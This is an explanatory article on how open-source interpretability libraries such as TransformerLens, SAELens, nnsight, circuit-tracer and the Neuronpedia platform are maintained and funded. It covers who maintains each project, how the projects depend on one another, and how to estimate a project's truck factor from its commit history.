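# How open-source interpretability software is maintained and paid for

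## What these projects are and what keeping them running involves

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Most researchers in the field work on language models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and they rely on a few free software tools. TransformerLens, SAELens, nnsight and circuit-tracer are libraries, packages of code that researchers install and use in their own programs. Neuronpedia is a website where people look up and test the internals of models. Most of these projects began with one or two people. Each needs a maintainer, who can accept changes and publish releases and is responsible for the project's condition.

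### How the software works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a large block of numbers, its activations, to the next. The model's weights stay the same between runs, while its activations depend on the text. Interpretability researchers usually want the activations, but according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, ordinary model code makes the weights fairly easy to access and the activations much harder.

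Hooks solve this problem. A hook is a named point inside a model where software can read or change the numbers as the model computes them. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the library inserts a module at each of these points that passes its input along unchanged. A researcher attaches a function to a point by name, and the function receives the activations when the run reaches that point. If the function returns nothing, the model continues as before; if it returns an altered block of the same shape, the model uses the altered numbers in everything it computes downstream. PyTorch, the framework in which developers write most of these models, provides the underlying mechanism. TransformerLens adds the names and a way to remove these functions automatically, so that one experiment does not affect the next.

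The following lines switch off a single attention head, one of the parts of a layer that carry information between positions in the text:

```python
def switch_off(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

scores = model.run_with_hooks(
    "Hello, world",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", switch_off)])
```

The name `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` selects the output of the heads in layer 5, and the function sets the output of head 3 to zero. `scores` then holds the model's scores for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Comparing these with the scores from a run on the same text without the hook shows how much that head mattered. In a common variant, activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to see whether the answer changes to match the first prompt.

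Users of nnsight specify what to read or overwrite inside a model in a block of ordinary Python, and the library carries out those steps as the model runs. SAELens is more specialised. It trains and loads sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time. circuit-tracer produces attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model contribute to a particular output.

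Large companies have had in-house interpretability tools for years. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the TransformerLens README that he built the library because open-source tooling frustrated him when he left and tried independent research. There was plenty of good software for using or training models, but very little for studying their internals. He modelled the library's core features on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool.

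### Libraries, hosted platforms and published datasets

A library needs releases and fixes. It runs on its users' machines, so an installed copy keeps working if the maintainer disappears, at least until the user changes something else on the machine. The cost is nearly all labour. Even a small release has many parts. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight, signed on 23 November 2026, consists of a source archive and 24 compiled files that cover Python 3.10 to 3.14 on Windows, Linux and macOS. Automated scripts compile these files, but somebody has to maintain the scripts.

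A hosted platform runs on its operators' servers, so when it stops, all its users lose access at once. It also needs a database and someone on call. Neuronpedia has a web application, a Postgres database, a server that writes and scores explanations of features, another that generates attribution graphs, and a separate inference server for every model that visitors can run. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, its tools need "no setup and no GPU", because the operators do the setup and supply the GPUs, the processors that run the models. Unlike library authors, the operators also manage user accounts, handle emailed requests to delete data, and store the results of earlier searches to reduce the load on the GPUs.

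One person can do all of this work for a while. In early 2024 Johnny Lin, Neuronpedia's founder, wrote that he was working more than 70 hours a week, doing all of the coding, design, operations, bug fixing and testing, and answering requests as well. He was applying for funding on Manifund, a website where donors pay for small projects, in a request titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He listed, as one way the project could fail, a lack of resources to host the service, maintain good uptime and scale to larger models.

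The third kind of project is a published dataset or set of trained SAEs, which needs storage and documentation. One example is Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related networks that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 3 models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced Neuronpedia pages for more than 64 million of its features across ten models in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. When they wrote, on 28 January 2026, the weights were final, but the team was still uploading the pages and labels for some models. Such data can take up a lot of storage. Lin (2025) reported in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that Neuronpedia's public data came to more than 4 terabytes when it went open source in March 2025.

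Nobody has to fix a file of finished weights, but users need to know what the weights belong to. An entry in SAELens's list of available SAEs gives the model, where the files are stored and an identifier for each SAE. In the example in Neuronpedia's README, that identifier is the name of a TransformerLens hook. A dataset can therefore become much less useful, even if its files are intact, when the documentation disappears or current software no longer recognizes the names.

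Many projects have more than one component. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025), for example, presented a library, nnsight, together with a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), on which researchers share GPUs and copies of models. If NDIF went offline, nnsight would still work on a laptop, but only with models small enough to run there. The projects also depend on each other. By January 2026, Neuronpedia made heavy use of SAELens, drew its graphs with circuit-tracer and ran several of its models through nnsight, so a fault in one of these libraries could cause problems on Neuronpedia, which has a different maintainer.

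### The four parts of maintenance

Maintenance consists of fixing bugs, keeping up with changes in the software a project builds on, improving the code and supporting users.

Many faults in this kind of software produce wrong results without stopping the program. Version 2.9.0 of TransformerLens fixed a fault in the Bloom family of models, which produced strange outputs whenever the user turned on a standard option that speeds up text generation by reusing earlier computation, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. Version 2.15.1 corrected how the library encoded the positions of words in Llama models, according to a later copy of *Releases*. A researcher who hits a fault like that may get a plausible graph of a computation that the real model never performs. In *Introducing*, the August announcement of a new engine for Neuronpedia called interp-engine, Lin (2026) wrote that his team had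 compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other interpretability engines, found several wrong results in the others, and helped to correct them. He was promoting a rival tool and did not name the engines, but he published the comparison scripts, so others can repeat the check.

Maintainers have to keep up with changes in the packages their software depends on, and they don't control when those changes come. TransformerLens 2.9.1 was released only because an outside package had changed, and 2.14.1 only to remove an upper limit on the version of PyTorch that users could install. The largest recent example is version 5 of Transformers, the library in which the company Hugging Face keeps standard versions of open-weight models. It came out in January 2026 and was the library's first major release in five years. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* list many removed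 functions and renamed settings, each of which breaks code that still uses the old form. Models also now load by default in whatever precision their developers saved them in, rather than in 32-bit precision, so a program that never specified a precision may keep running but give slightly different numbers.

Hugging Face also said that minor releases would now come every week instead of every five. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that transformers had reached version 5.22.0 by 29 October 2026. That is closer to one minor release every two weeks than one a week, but still more than twice the old pace. Most of these releases will not break anything, but maintainers of dependent libraries have to check each one.

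Improving the code means restructuring it to make later work easier, often without any change that users can see. *TransformerLens 2.0*, a post Bryce Meyer wrote about a month after becoming primary maintainer, describes a single file of almost 3,000 lines that held 18 separate components in no helpful order. Meyer moved each component into its own file without requiring changes to anyone else's code. He also separated the automated tests that check one piece in isolation from those that check pieces working together, so that a failure points to its cause. Lin's team paused most major changes to the Neuronpedia platform for two months in early 2025 to tidy and document the code before publishing it. Lin still said the biggest risk was that outsiders would find the code too poorly documented or structured to use.

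Supporting users includes handling questions, bug reports, requests and code from volunteers. When Meyer took over, many contributions had been waiting a long time for a reply. In the first month, he and the contributors dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people, but the tracker was still full of unanswered issues. Meyer was a software engineer, not a researcher, so he also interviewed about a dozen users to learn what they did with the library. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) promised a standing user survey and invited anyone with a serious bug to book a call. Support also includes guides for moving to a new version, which came with both TransformerLens 3 and version 6 of SAELens.

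### Why research rewards new papers more than upkeep

Hardly any of this work yields a paper, and universities hire and promote people based on papers. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), a survey of publishing practice, describes evaluation committees that count citations and articles in high-impact journals but not software. Citing a tool would help its developers, but many projects that build on other people's software never credit them. Maintaining software earns even less credit than writing it. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) says that maintenance may eventually bring in more citations, but it earns far less credit than a new paper for the same effort, so the motivation to continue declines.

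Maintaining research software does the most harm to the careers of people without a permanent job. A report from particle physics, *CompF5* (2022), warns that maintenance and documentation can pull early-career scientists away from the analysis that their field recognises. *An Environment for Sustainable Research Software in Germany and Beyond* (2020) says that developers of research software publish fewer papers than their colleagues and that funding for upkeep is scarce. Students do much of the programming, and a contributor to a workshop on software grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (2020), concluded that academia was poorly suited to maintaining software in the long run because the work is neglected once they graduate. A more hopeful comment from the same workshop was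 that projects that are good at taking in outside contributions can get small updates from their users.

Most of this evidence is testimony rather than measurement, and it comes from people who build research software and would benefit if the rewards changed. *Infrastructure Engineering* (2024) cites one small study in which developers stopped working on much published research software soon after the accompanying paper came out. That is consistent with the incentives, although some of those programs may simply have served their purpose. In *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025), NSF-funded investigators recommend valuing software like papers in grant reports and basing renewals partly on how widely people adopt the software.

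Interpretability has the same problem on a small scale. The recommended citation in the TransformerLens README, dated 2022, credits Nanda and Joseph Bloom but neither of the two maintainers listed there. So a paper that uses it gives no credit to whoever fixed the library last month. The nnsight developers published a conference paper on their system, with twenty authors, but they don't get another paper for a release such as 0.8.4.

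### What an unmaintained library costs its users

The first problem is that the code behind old results stops running. This can happen even in an active project. Meyer found that code written for TransformerLens 1.0 could fail on version 1.17 because earlier developers had renamed or removed things. He responded by adopting semantic versioning, a convention under which developers remove or rename things only when the first number of the version changes. Without a maintainer, nobody can keep that promise, and the libraries a project depends on keep changing. Hugging Face's Transformers library used to have a built-in option for switching off chosen attention heads, the same experiment as in the example above. Version 5 removed it, and Hugging Face advised people who need the option to stay on version 4.

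Staying on an old version leads to the second problem, because support for new models comes in new versions. A researcher who freezes her packages can reproduce her earlier findings but cannot check whether they hold for a model released this year. TransformerLens had a maintainer, but Larson wrote that before version 3.0 its support for new models had lagged behind the field and requests for particular models were piling up.

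The third problem is repeated work. Every group without a working tool writes its own hooks and loading code, and makes its own mistakes in them. *An Environment for Sustainable Research Software in Germany and Beyond* argues that funders recover what they spend on sustaining shared software by not paying for the same development repeatedly.

In a 2025 comment on the Manifund page where Meyer raised money for TransformerLens, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote that over 500 public GitHub repositories relied on the package, including some from Meta and from the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Ali was urging readers to donate and did not explain how he had counted. A count of public repositories is also a poor guide to the number of active users, because it includes abandoned exercises and omits private code. The package is used in teaching as well. Callum McDougall,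 whose ARENA tutorials use TransformerLens to introduce newcomers to the field, commented on the same page that the library had been invaluable in creating them, and called keeping such libraries running smoothly "a neglected and difficult task".

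## Finding out who builds and maintains each project

Anyone who wants to know whether a library will still work next year first has to find out who is responsible for it. This information is seldom in one place. It is usually spread across the README (the introductory page of a code repository), the repository's history and the index from which users install the package. These sources often disagree because people update them at different times.

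### Where to look, and how each sign can mislead

The README is the quickest place to start, but it can be out of date. The top of the TransformerLens README lists two maintainers, Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson, but the credits further down list only Meyer. Larson announced in April 2026 that he had been the primary maintainer since February because Meyer needed to step back. Somebody has apparently edited the README since then, because it puts the number of model families at more than 50, up from 48 in the April release, but the credits still list only Meyer.

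Copies of a README last even longer. *SAE Lens*, the SAELens package page for the old version 3.9.2, lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers. SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch*, a summary on a site that catalogues software, lists Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin. The recommended citation in the SAELens documentation has the same four names in the same order, so the site probably took them from there. A citation credits past work, and some of those people may no longer maintain the library. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues described only Chanin as actively developing it.

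The next thing to check is the account that owns the repository. All the main projects keep their code on GitHub, where a repository's address starts with the name of a person's or organisation's account. Whoever controls that account can delete the repository or shut other people out. SAELens used to be at `jbloomAus/SAELens`, on Bloom's own account, and is now at `decoderesearch/SAELens`. Neuronpedia's README still linked to the old address in April 2026. GitHub redirects such links, so there is little reason to correct them.

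A project's GitHub account may reveal little about who builds the project. The page of Decode Research, the organisation that runs Neuronpedia, shows one repository, SAELens, and no public members. GitHub hides an organisation's members unless they choose to appear, so an empty list doesn't mean that nobody works there. Neuronpedia's code is instead on the personal account of its founder, Johnny Lin. circuit-tracer, which Anthropic released, is on an account called `safety-research`. That name doesn't identify Anthropic or the researchers who wrote the library.

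A recent release shows that the publishing process still works, but not that anyone has done much to the software. SAELens's release list shows version 6.20.1 on 28 October 2025, one day after 6.20.0, and its only change is a correction to the publishing settings. The name on a release may not show who did the work either. A change from Chanin's account set up automatic releases for SAELens, according to a change log reproduced by Safety, a service that checks Python packages for security problems. A script then publishes a new version after maintainers accept certain kinds of change, and the release may carry the script's name. The list of changes is more useful. The notes for TransformerLens 2.15.0 list three changes from three accounts, only one of which is Meyer's.

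A gap in a project's blog posts can also be misleading. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, has no posts between 6 August and 12 November 2025. The November post, subtitled "We Waited Too Long to Release an Update Post", announces a long list of new models and features, so the team had kept working during the gap.

The best evidence is a list of the people who merge changes, meaning that they accept proposed code into the project. Only people with write access can do this. Release notes usually credit the author of a change and leave out the person who merged it, but GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, can retrieve the names:

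```
gh pr list --repo decoderesearch/SAELens --state merged --limit 100 \
  --json mergedBy --jq '.[].mergedBy.login' | sort | uniq -c
```

This prints each account that merged any of the last 100 accepted proposals, with the number it merged. It misses maintainers who change the main copy of the code without opening a proposal. In a quiet project, the last 100 proposals may go back several years, so the dates are worth checking.

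A similar command lists the oldest open issues that nobody has answered:

```
gh issue list --repo decoderesearch/SAELens --state open \
  --search "comments:0 sort:created-asc"
```

The age of these issues matters more than the total number of open ones. Neuronpedia had 72 open issues in mid-April 2026, but some were probably plans rather than neglected complaints, because Lin had written a year earlier that his team was moving its own to-do list and roadmap into the same tracker. A short list can also mislead if a maintainer closes old issues in bulk without fixing them. Some support also happens outside the tracker. The TransformerLens README directs people with larger questions to a Slack workspace, where an outsider can't easily see who gets a reply.

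The last place to check is the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which users install the libraries. Each package's page lists the accounts that own its name and can upload new versions. These accounts may not match the people who merge changes, since a project can have several people reviewing code and only one who can publish it. DepScope's *sae-lens*, an entry in a directory of packages, lists 239 published versions of SAELens and one maintainer, which means one PyPI account rather than one person working on the code. An account can also keep its rights long after its owner has left the project, and automatic publishing can release new versions without anyone logging in.

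A project's GitHub star count is the weakest evidence of how it is maintained, though many people look at it first. A star is a bookmark, and people rarely remove one when they stop using a project, so the total mostly reflects past interest. Star counts are also a poor guide to importance. In April 2026, the nnsight team's GitHub page, *National Deep Inference Fabric* (NDIF), listed 891 stars for nnsight and 44 for the server that handles every remote nnsight request.

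When the evidence about who maintains a project conflicts, a recent statement from a named person is more reliable than an undated list of maintainers. If there is no such statement, the simplest option is to ask in the project's issue tracker who can merge changes and who can publish releases.

### The projects in November 2026

The table also covers some smaller or older tools. nnterp extends nnsight by giving the parts of different models the same names. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) group pyvene with TransformerLens and nnsight as libraries that provide access to a model's internals, and list dictionary_learning and sparsify among the libraries for training SAEs. The non-profit research group EleutherAI develops sparsify, as well as delphi, which writes and scores explanations of features. Captum and Inseq estimate how much each part of an input contributed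 to a model's output. CircuitsVis draws data such as attention patterns, baukit is a small toolkit for reading and changing activations, and Lucid makes pictures of what the parts of an image model respond to.

A date in the maintainer column is the date of the evidence. "By" before a date in the last column means the version was already out on that date.

| Project | Creator | Present maintainer | Institutional home | Last release |
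|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda | Jonah Larson, primary maintainer since February 2026; the README also lists Bryce Meyer | None named; has its own GitHub account | 3.1.0, by 30 April 2026 |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom | David Chanin (April 2026) | Decode Research | 6.43.0, by May 2026 |
| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | Johnny Lin (August 2026) | Decode Research | Hosted platform; latest announcement 9 November 2026 |
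| nnsight | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman (January 2026) | NDIF, at Northeastern University | 0.8.4, 23 November 2026 |
| nnterp | Clément Dumas | Clément Dumas (January 2026) | NDIF's GitHub account | Not established; code updated 5 April 2026 |
| circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski | Michael Hanna (April 2026) | Released by Anthropic | 0.3.1, by 28 January 2026 |
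| pyvene | Wu and colleagues | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| dictionary_learning | Marks and colleagues | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| sparsify | Not established | Not established | EleutherAI | Not established |
| delphi | Not established | Not established | EleutherAI | Not established |
| Captum | Kokhlikyan and colleagues | Not established | Not established | Not established |
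| Inseq | Sarti and colleagues | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| CircuitsVis | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| baukit | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Lucid | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" marks an open question, so the project may still have a maintainer and be publishing. Users should be able to fill most of the gaps in a few minutes with the two commands above and the package's page on PyPI. The creators listed for pyvene, dictionary_learning, Captum and Inseq are the people Hanna and colleagues cite, but others may have written much of the code.

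Some of the release entries may already be out of date. The TransformerLens version number comes from DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), which was last updated on 30 April. At that point version 3.0 was two weeks old and Larson was promising a quick series of fixes. SAELens also changes fast, going from version 6.20 in late October 2025 to 6.43 by May 2026.

### Individuals, a non-profit, a university and a company

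Nanda created TransformerLens, Meyer took it over, and Larson succeeded him. Larson is a software engineer with ten years of experience, mostly in business software, and he knew Meyer from an earlier job. Meyer introduced him to the library, and he began contributing in autumn 2025, a few months before he became primary maintainer. The README lists no university or company as the project's home. The repository is on an account named after the project, so it doesn't have to move when the maintainer changes, but no institution has a duty to find the next maintainer.

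Decode Research is a small non-profit organisation responsible for Neuronpedia and SAELens. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) lists Decode Research as the website's builder and operator, Lin as the primary contributor, and Ashgro Inc as the fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered non-profit that receives and administers money for a project with no legal entity of its own. Decode's donation page covers "Neuronpedia, SAELens, and more" and also lists Ashgro as the host.

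Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model, using data and code that OpenAI had published. An early version was a game in which players explained what neurons respond to. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and by Lin's account half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one research question, and in early 2024, on Bloom's advice, Lin closed it and turned the site into a platform for researchers.

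Bloom started SAELens, and Meyer still called it "Joseph Bloom's SAELens" when he announced TransformerLens 2.0 and removed TransformerLens's own SAE code. SAELens now belongs to Decode Research, and Chanin does the publicly visible work on it. The April update, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), credits Chanin with adding a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features that lets researchers test an SAE against known answers.

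It's unclear how many people now work at Decode Research. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* listed Lin as the lead for Neuronpedia and Tigges as science lead and director. The organisation has two projects, but much of Neuronpedia still depends on Lin. A repository on a personal GitHub account has a single owner, and other contributors can't transfer it to a new account. As of April 2026, researchers who wanted to upload their own data to Neuronpedia's main store also had to email Lin first, according to the README.

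nnsight has a university team behind it. Its home is NDIF, which is based at Northeastern University in Boston. NDIF's GitHub account held 15 repositories in April 2026. They included nnsight, the server for remote experiments, nnterp and Workbench, a website for exploring models without writing much code. The team had updated the first three of these, and Workbench too, within the previous two weeks.

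Chanin and colleagues single out Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Bau for their work on nnsight, and Clément Dumas for nnterp. A shared account, like the one that hosts nnsight, makes it easier for one member of a team to continue another's work. nnsight's 891 stars and 51 open issues are totals for the project, so they don't show whether anyone does this or how the team divides the work. The account's description is also out of date, since it still calls NDIF "a proposed research computing project" above a link to the working service.

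circuit-tracer is a company release that outsiders help to maintain. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in the Anthropic Fellows program, with two Anthropic researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, as mentors. In the paper on the library, Hanna's affiliation is the University of Amsterdam and the other three authors' is Anthropic. Anthropic invited other researchers to extend the tools and sent questions to the issue tracker, but made no commitment to maintain them.

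Much of the later work has come from outside Anthropic. Chanin and colleagues thank Hanna (a university researcher), Fiotto-Kaufman (a member of the NDIF team) and Chanin himself (the developer of SAELens) for version 0.3.1 of what they call "Anthropic's open sourced library". In April 2026 Lin and colleagues reported that Hanna and Zheng Zhao had added support for a new type of transcoder, to make the library work with a paper from Meta. (Transcoders are small networks, similar to SAEs, that predict the output of part of a layer from its input.) Anthropic's name on the library is therefore a much better guide to where it came from than to who will fix it. Who fixes it could change if Hanna moves on, since he appears in all of these accounts.

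### How the projects depend on each other

In January 2026 Neuronpedia relied on nnterp, SAELens, circuit-tracer and nnsight, according to Chanin and colleagues. Version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer had made attribution graphs possible for Google's Gemma 3 models. The models that ran through nnsight included Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and nnterp made it easier to find the same hook points in each. According to its README, Neuronpedia also depended on delphi for its explanations and on TransformerLens for the model names in its settings.

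These libraries also depend on one another. circuit-tracer runs the model it is analysing through either TransformerLens, the default, or nnsight. At first it worked only with selected models. The nnsight option in version 0.3.1 extended it to any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, as long as the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. nnterp is built on nnsight. SAELens requires TransformerLens, so installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens.

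A decision in one project can therefore create work in several others. Until version 3.0, TransformerLens was built around `HookedTransformer`, a component that holds the library's own version of a model. Larson has deprecated it and plans to remove it in the next major version. According to Hanna and colleagues, circuit-tracer's default mode is an extension of that component. SAELens has its own extension, `HookedSAETransformer`. If Larson removes the component, Hanna and Chanin will have to rewrite these parts, or their users will have to stay on an old version of TransformerLens.

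Both libraries have some protection. circuit-tracer has its nnsight mode, and the SAEs in SAELens are ordinary PyTorch components, so researchers can use them with activations from any source. Larson has said he will tell users if the removal becomes official, and the old component will keep working in every 3.x release. Downstream projects therefore have time to prepare, provided each still has someone to do the work.

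The projects share people as well as code. Bloom appears in the recommended citation for TransformerLens, started SAELens and helped to set Neuronpedia's direction. Chanin, who develops SAELens, and Fiotto-Kaufman, who develops nnsight, both worked on circuit-tracer. This overlap makes it easier to fix a fault that involves two libraries, because the person who understands the cause may already know the other library's code. It also makes the projects less independent than their separate repositories suggest. If Chanin left the field, SAELens would lose its active developer and circuit-tracer would lose one of the three people behind version 0.3.1.

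Neuronpedia's dependencies have changed since January. On 31 August 2026 Lin announced that his team had written interp-engine from scratch to run all of the site's production work, including circuit tracing, steering (changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour) and the display of activations. By default it runs on vLLM, a widely used program for generating text from language models quickly, and it gives researchers the same 34 hook points in every type of model. Lin doesn't say which of the older libraries the site still uses. The new engine probably reduces the site's reliance on nnsight and TransformerLens for running models, but it matters less for SAELens, which researchers also use to train SAEs.

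The change gives Lin's team more control over a central part of the site, but also more to maintain. When a new model comes out, the team now has to add support for it to interp-engine, whereas before it could wait for the nnsight or TransformerLens developers to support it. Lin expects to keep adding models because Neuronpedia relies on the engine. He has also published the engine for other researchers, so anyone who uses it also depends on his small team.

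## Measuring how far a project depends on one person

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a project's code without anyone who knows it. The name comes from asking how many people a truck would have to hit for that to happen. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote to the mailing list for Python, the language of most interpretability libraries, after a meeting about whether to use it. The main objection at the meeting had been that Python depended on its creator, Guido van Rossum. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, retell this story and propose a way to calculate the truck factor from a project's history.

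### The algorithm

The algorithm uses the history kept by Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, which records every commit (a saved set of changes) and its author. It first lists the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation, examples and code copied from other projects. It then merges the identities of developers who have used several names or email addresses, and traces the history of each file. Next, it gives each developer a degree-of-authorship score (DOA) for every file they have worked on:

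DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if someone else did. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Creating a file adds as much to the developer's score as making six or seven later changes to it. Because of the logarithm, the first few changes by other people lower the score much more than later ones do. The constants come from earlier experiments on other software.

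A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file, so one file can have several authors. Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds after inspecting 120 files from six popular projects. They compared the results with a ranking of each file's developers by the number of lines each had last edited, and 91% of the file authors were in the top three.

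Finally, the algorithm removes developers one at a time, starting with the author of the most files, and stops when fewer than half the files still have an author. The truck factor is the number of people it has removed.

### A worked example

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have written a small library with six files. In this example, creating a file doesn't also count as a change to it.

| File | Creator | Later changes | Scores | Authors |
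|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hooks.py` | Ada | Ada 10, Ben 2 | Ada 5.68, Ben 2.85 | Ada |
| `model.py` | Ada | Ada 6, Cleo 1 | Ada 5.15, Cleo 2.83 | Ada |
| `loading.py` | Ada | Ada 4 | Ada 5.05 | Ada |
| `cache.py` | Ada | Ada 1, Ben 8 | Ada 3.85, Ben 4.38 | Ada, Ben |
| `plots.py` | Ben | Ben 3 | Ben 4.88 | Ben |
| `training.py` | Cleo | Cleo 5, Ada 3 | Cleo 4.77, Ada 3.21 | Cleo |

For example, Ada's score for `cache.py` is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 1 − 0.321 × ln(9) = 3.85. That is 88% of Ben's score, so both count as authors.

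Ada is an author of four files, so the algorithm removes her first. Exactly half of the files, three of six, still have an author, so it removes Ben next. That leaves only `training.py` with an author, so the truck factor is 2.

This result depends heavily on `cache.py`. If Ben had changed that file only once, his score would be 3.23, just under the minimum. If Ada then left, four of the six files would have no author, so the truck factor would be 1. A second change by Ben, however small, would make him an author and bring the truck factor back to 2. Ada would remain an author of `cache.py` until Ben had changed it 12 times, even if she had forgotten how it worked.

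### How far to trust the number

Avelino and colleagues checked their algorithm's results by surveying developers of popular GitHub projects, and got usable replies from 62 projects. Of the 58 projects that gave a clear answer, 49 agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified their main developers. But only 30 of 57 agreed, even partly, that losing these people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that someone else could take over. The algorithm is therefore better at identifying the main developers than at predicting what will happen when they leave.

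Some developers objected that the formula favours people who wrote a lot of code years ago but no longer work on the project. Others said it treats every file as equally important, and that losing the author of a file that never changes does little harm. Reorganising code can also distort the result, because splitting a file can cut the new files off from their history. For example, when Bryce Meyer moved TransformerLens's components into separate files, the algorithm could have counted him as the creator of code that other people had written.

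The choice of files can matter even more. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included its thousands of short, mostly independent installation recipes, but only 2 when they excluded them. An interpretability library could have the same problem if many volunteers each contribute the code for one family of models while one person maintains the hooks that all the models share. The truck factor is therefore worth calculating for the shared code alone.

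Later tools keep the removal procedure but change the authorship formula. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) presents a tool of the same name for seeing where knowledge is concentrated. The tool uses a different model of expertise, which had made the algorithm more accurate in an earlier study.

### The share of commits

A quicker measure is one minus the top committer's share of all commits. A score of 0 means that one person made every commit, and a score near 1 means that many people share the work. In the example above, if every creation and change were a separate commit, Ada would have made 28 of 49, for a score of 0.43. This command calculates the score for any repository that a user has downloaded with its full history:

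```
git shortlog -sn --no-merges HEAD |
  awk '{t+=$1; if ($1>m) m=$1} END {print 1-m/t}'
```

Few interpretability tools have published scores. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects public data on open-source projects, gives a score of 0.362 to a library that trains SAEs on vision transformers, a type of image model. Six people made the library's 497 commits, and the score implies that the top committer made about 317 of them. The count has no exact date, but the library's citation file lists April 2025 as the release date. Ecosyste.ms leaves the commit statistics blank for nnsight.

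Pull requests, which are proposals to change the code, give a lower limit on the score for TransformerLens. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats*, an undated record, counts 102 pull requests from 36 people in one year. Since each of the other 35 people made at least one, the most active person made at most 67. The score based on pull requests is therefore at least 0.34. It could be much higher, and it doesn't measure how much work each proposal took.

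Duplicate identities can make these scores misleading. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / adsr/mle committers* gives 0.299 for a project outside this field, but one developer appears there under three email addresses, which together account for 509 of the 522 commits. The true score is about 0.02. Git can merge such identities if the repository lists them in a `.mailmap` file.

A score for a project's whole history also doesn't show whether anyone still works on it. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ai-safety-foundation / sparse_autoencoder issue stats* lists 120 pull requests for an older SAE library, including 28 from people without collaborator status, but none in the year before the late-2025 count. Adding `--since="1 year ago"` to the `git shortlog` command limits it to commits from the past year.

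### How often projects lose their main developers

Low truck factors are common. In a 2016 study of 133 popular GitHub projects, Avelino and colleagues found that 45 (34%) had a truck factor of 1 and 42 (31%) had a truck factor of 2. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

A larger study found even more dependence on one or two people. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) started with 3,000 of the most-starred repositories on GitHub and removed those that weren't software or had short or incomplete histories, which left 1,932. The truck factor was 1 in 57% of these and 2 in another 25%. The 2016 study left out the projects with the fewest developers, commits and files, which probably explains part of the difference.

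The 2019 study then looked for projects that had lost all the developers who made up their truck factor. It counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the repository's latest commit. By this test, 315 projects (16%) had lost them all at least once, and 59% of these losses came in the first two years of development.

Of those 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person became a main developer. In 86% of the surviving projects, only one person did. Most of the new main developers (64%) arrived in the first year after the loss. In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new main developers had contributed before the loss, and in 41% they were all newcomers.

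Having many past contributors didn't seem to protect a project. Projects that survived the loss of their main developers had a median of 32 developers at the time, compared with 47 for those that didn't recover. The survivors were also younger, with a median age of three years rather than four. Avelino and colleagues suggest that some of the older projects may already have had all the features they needed.

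The 41% survival rate is probably too high for projects with a single maintainer, because the study leaves out some of the clearest failures. If the only developer leaves and nobody commits afterwards, that developer's last commit is also the latest in the repository, so the study doesn't count the project as abandoned. The researchers also removed projects whose descriptions said they were unmaintained.

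Some apparent departures, however, are only long breaks. About 18% of the main developers in the 2019 study had gone more than a year without a commit and then returned. *Myth* (2024), which questions whether losing core developers is critical for open-source communities, describes a separate study of 18 projects. In that study, 45% of core developers stopped contributing for at least a year, and those who left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

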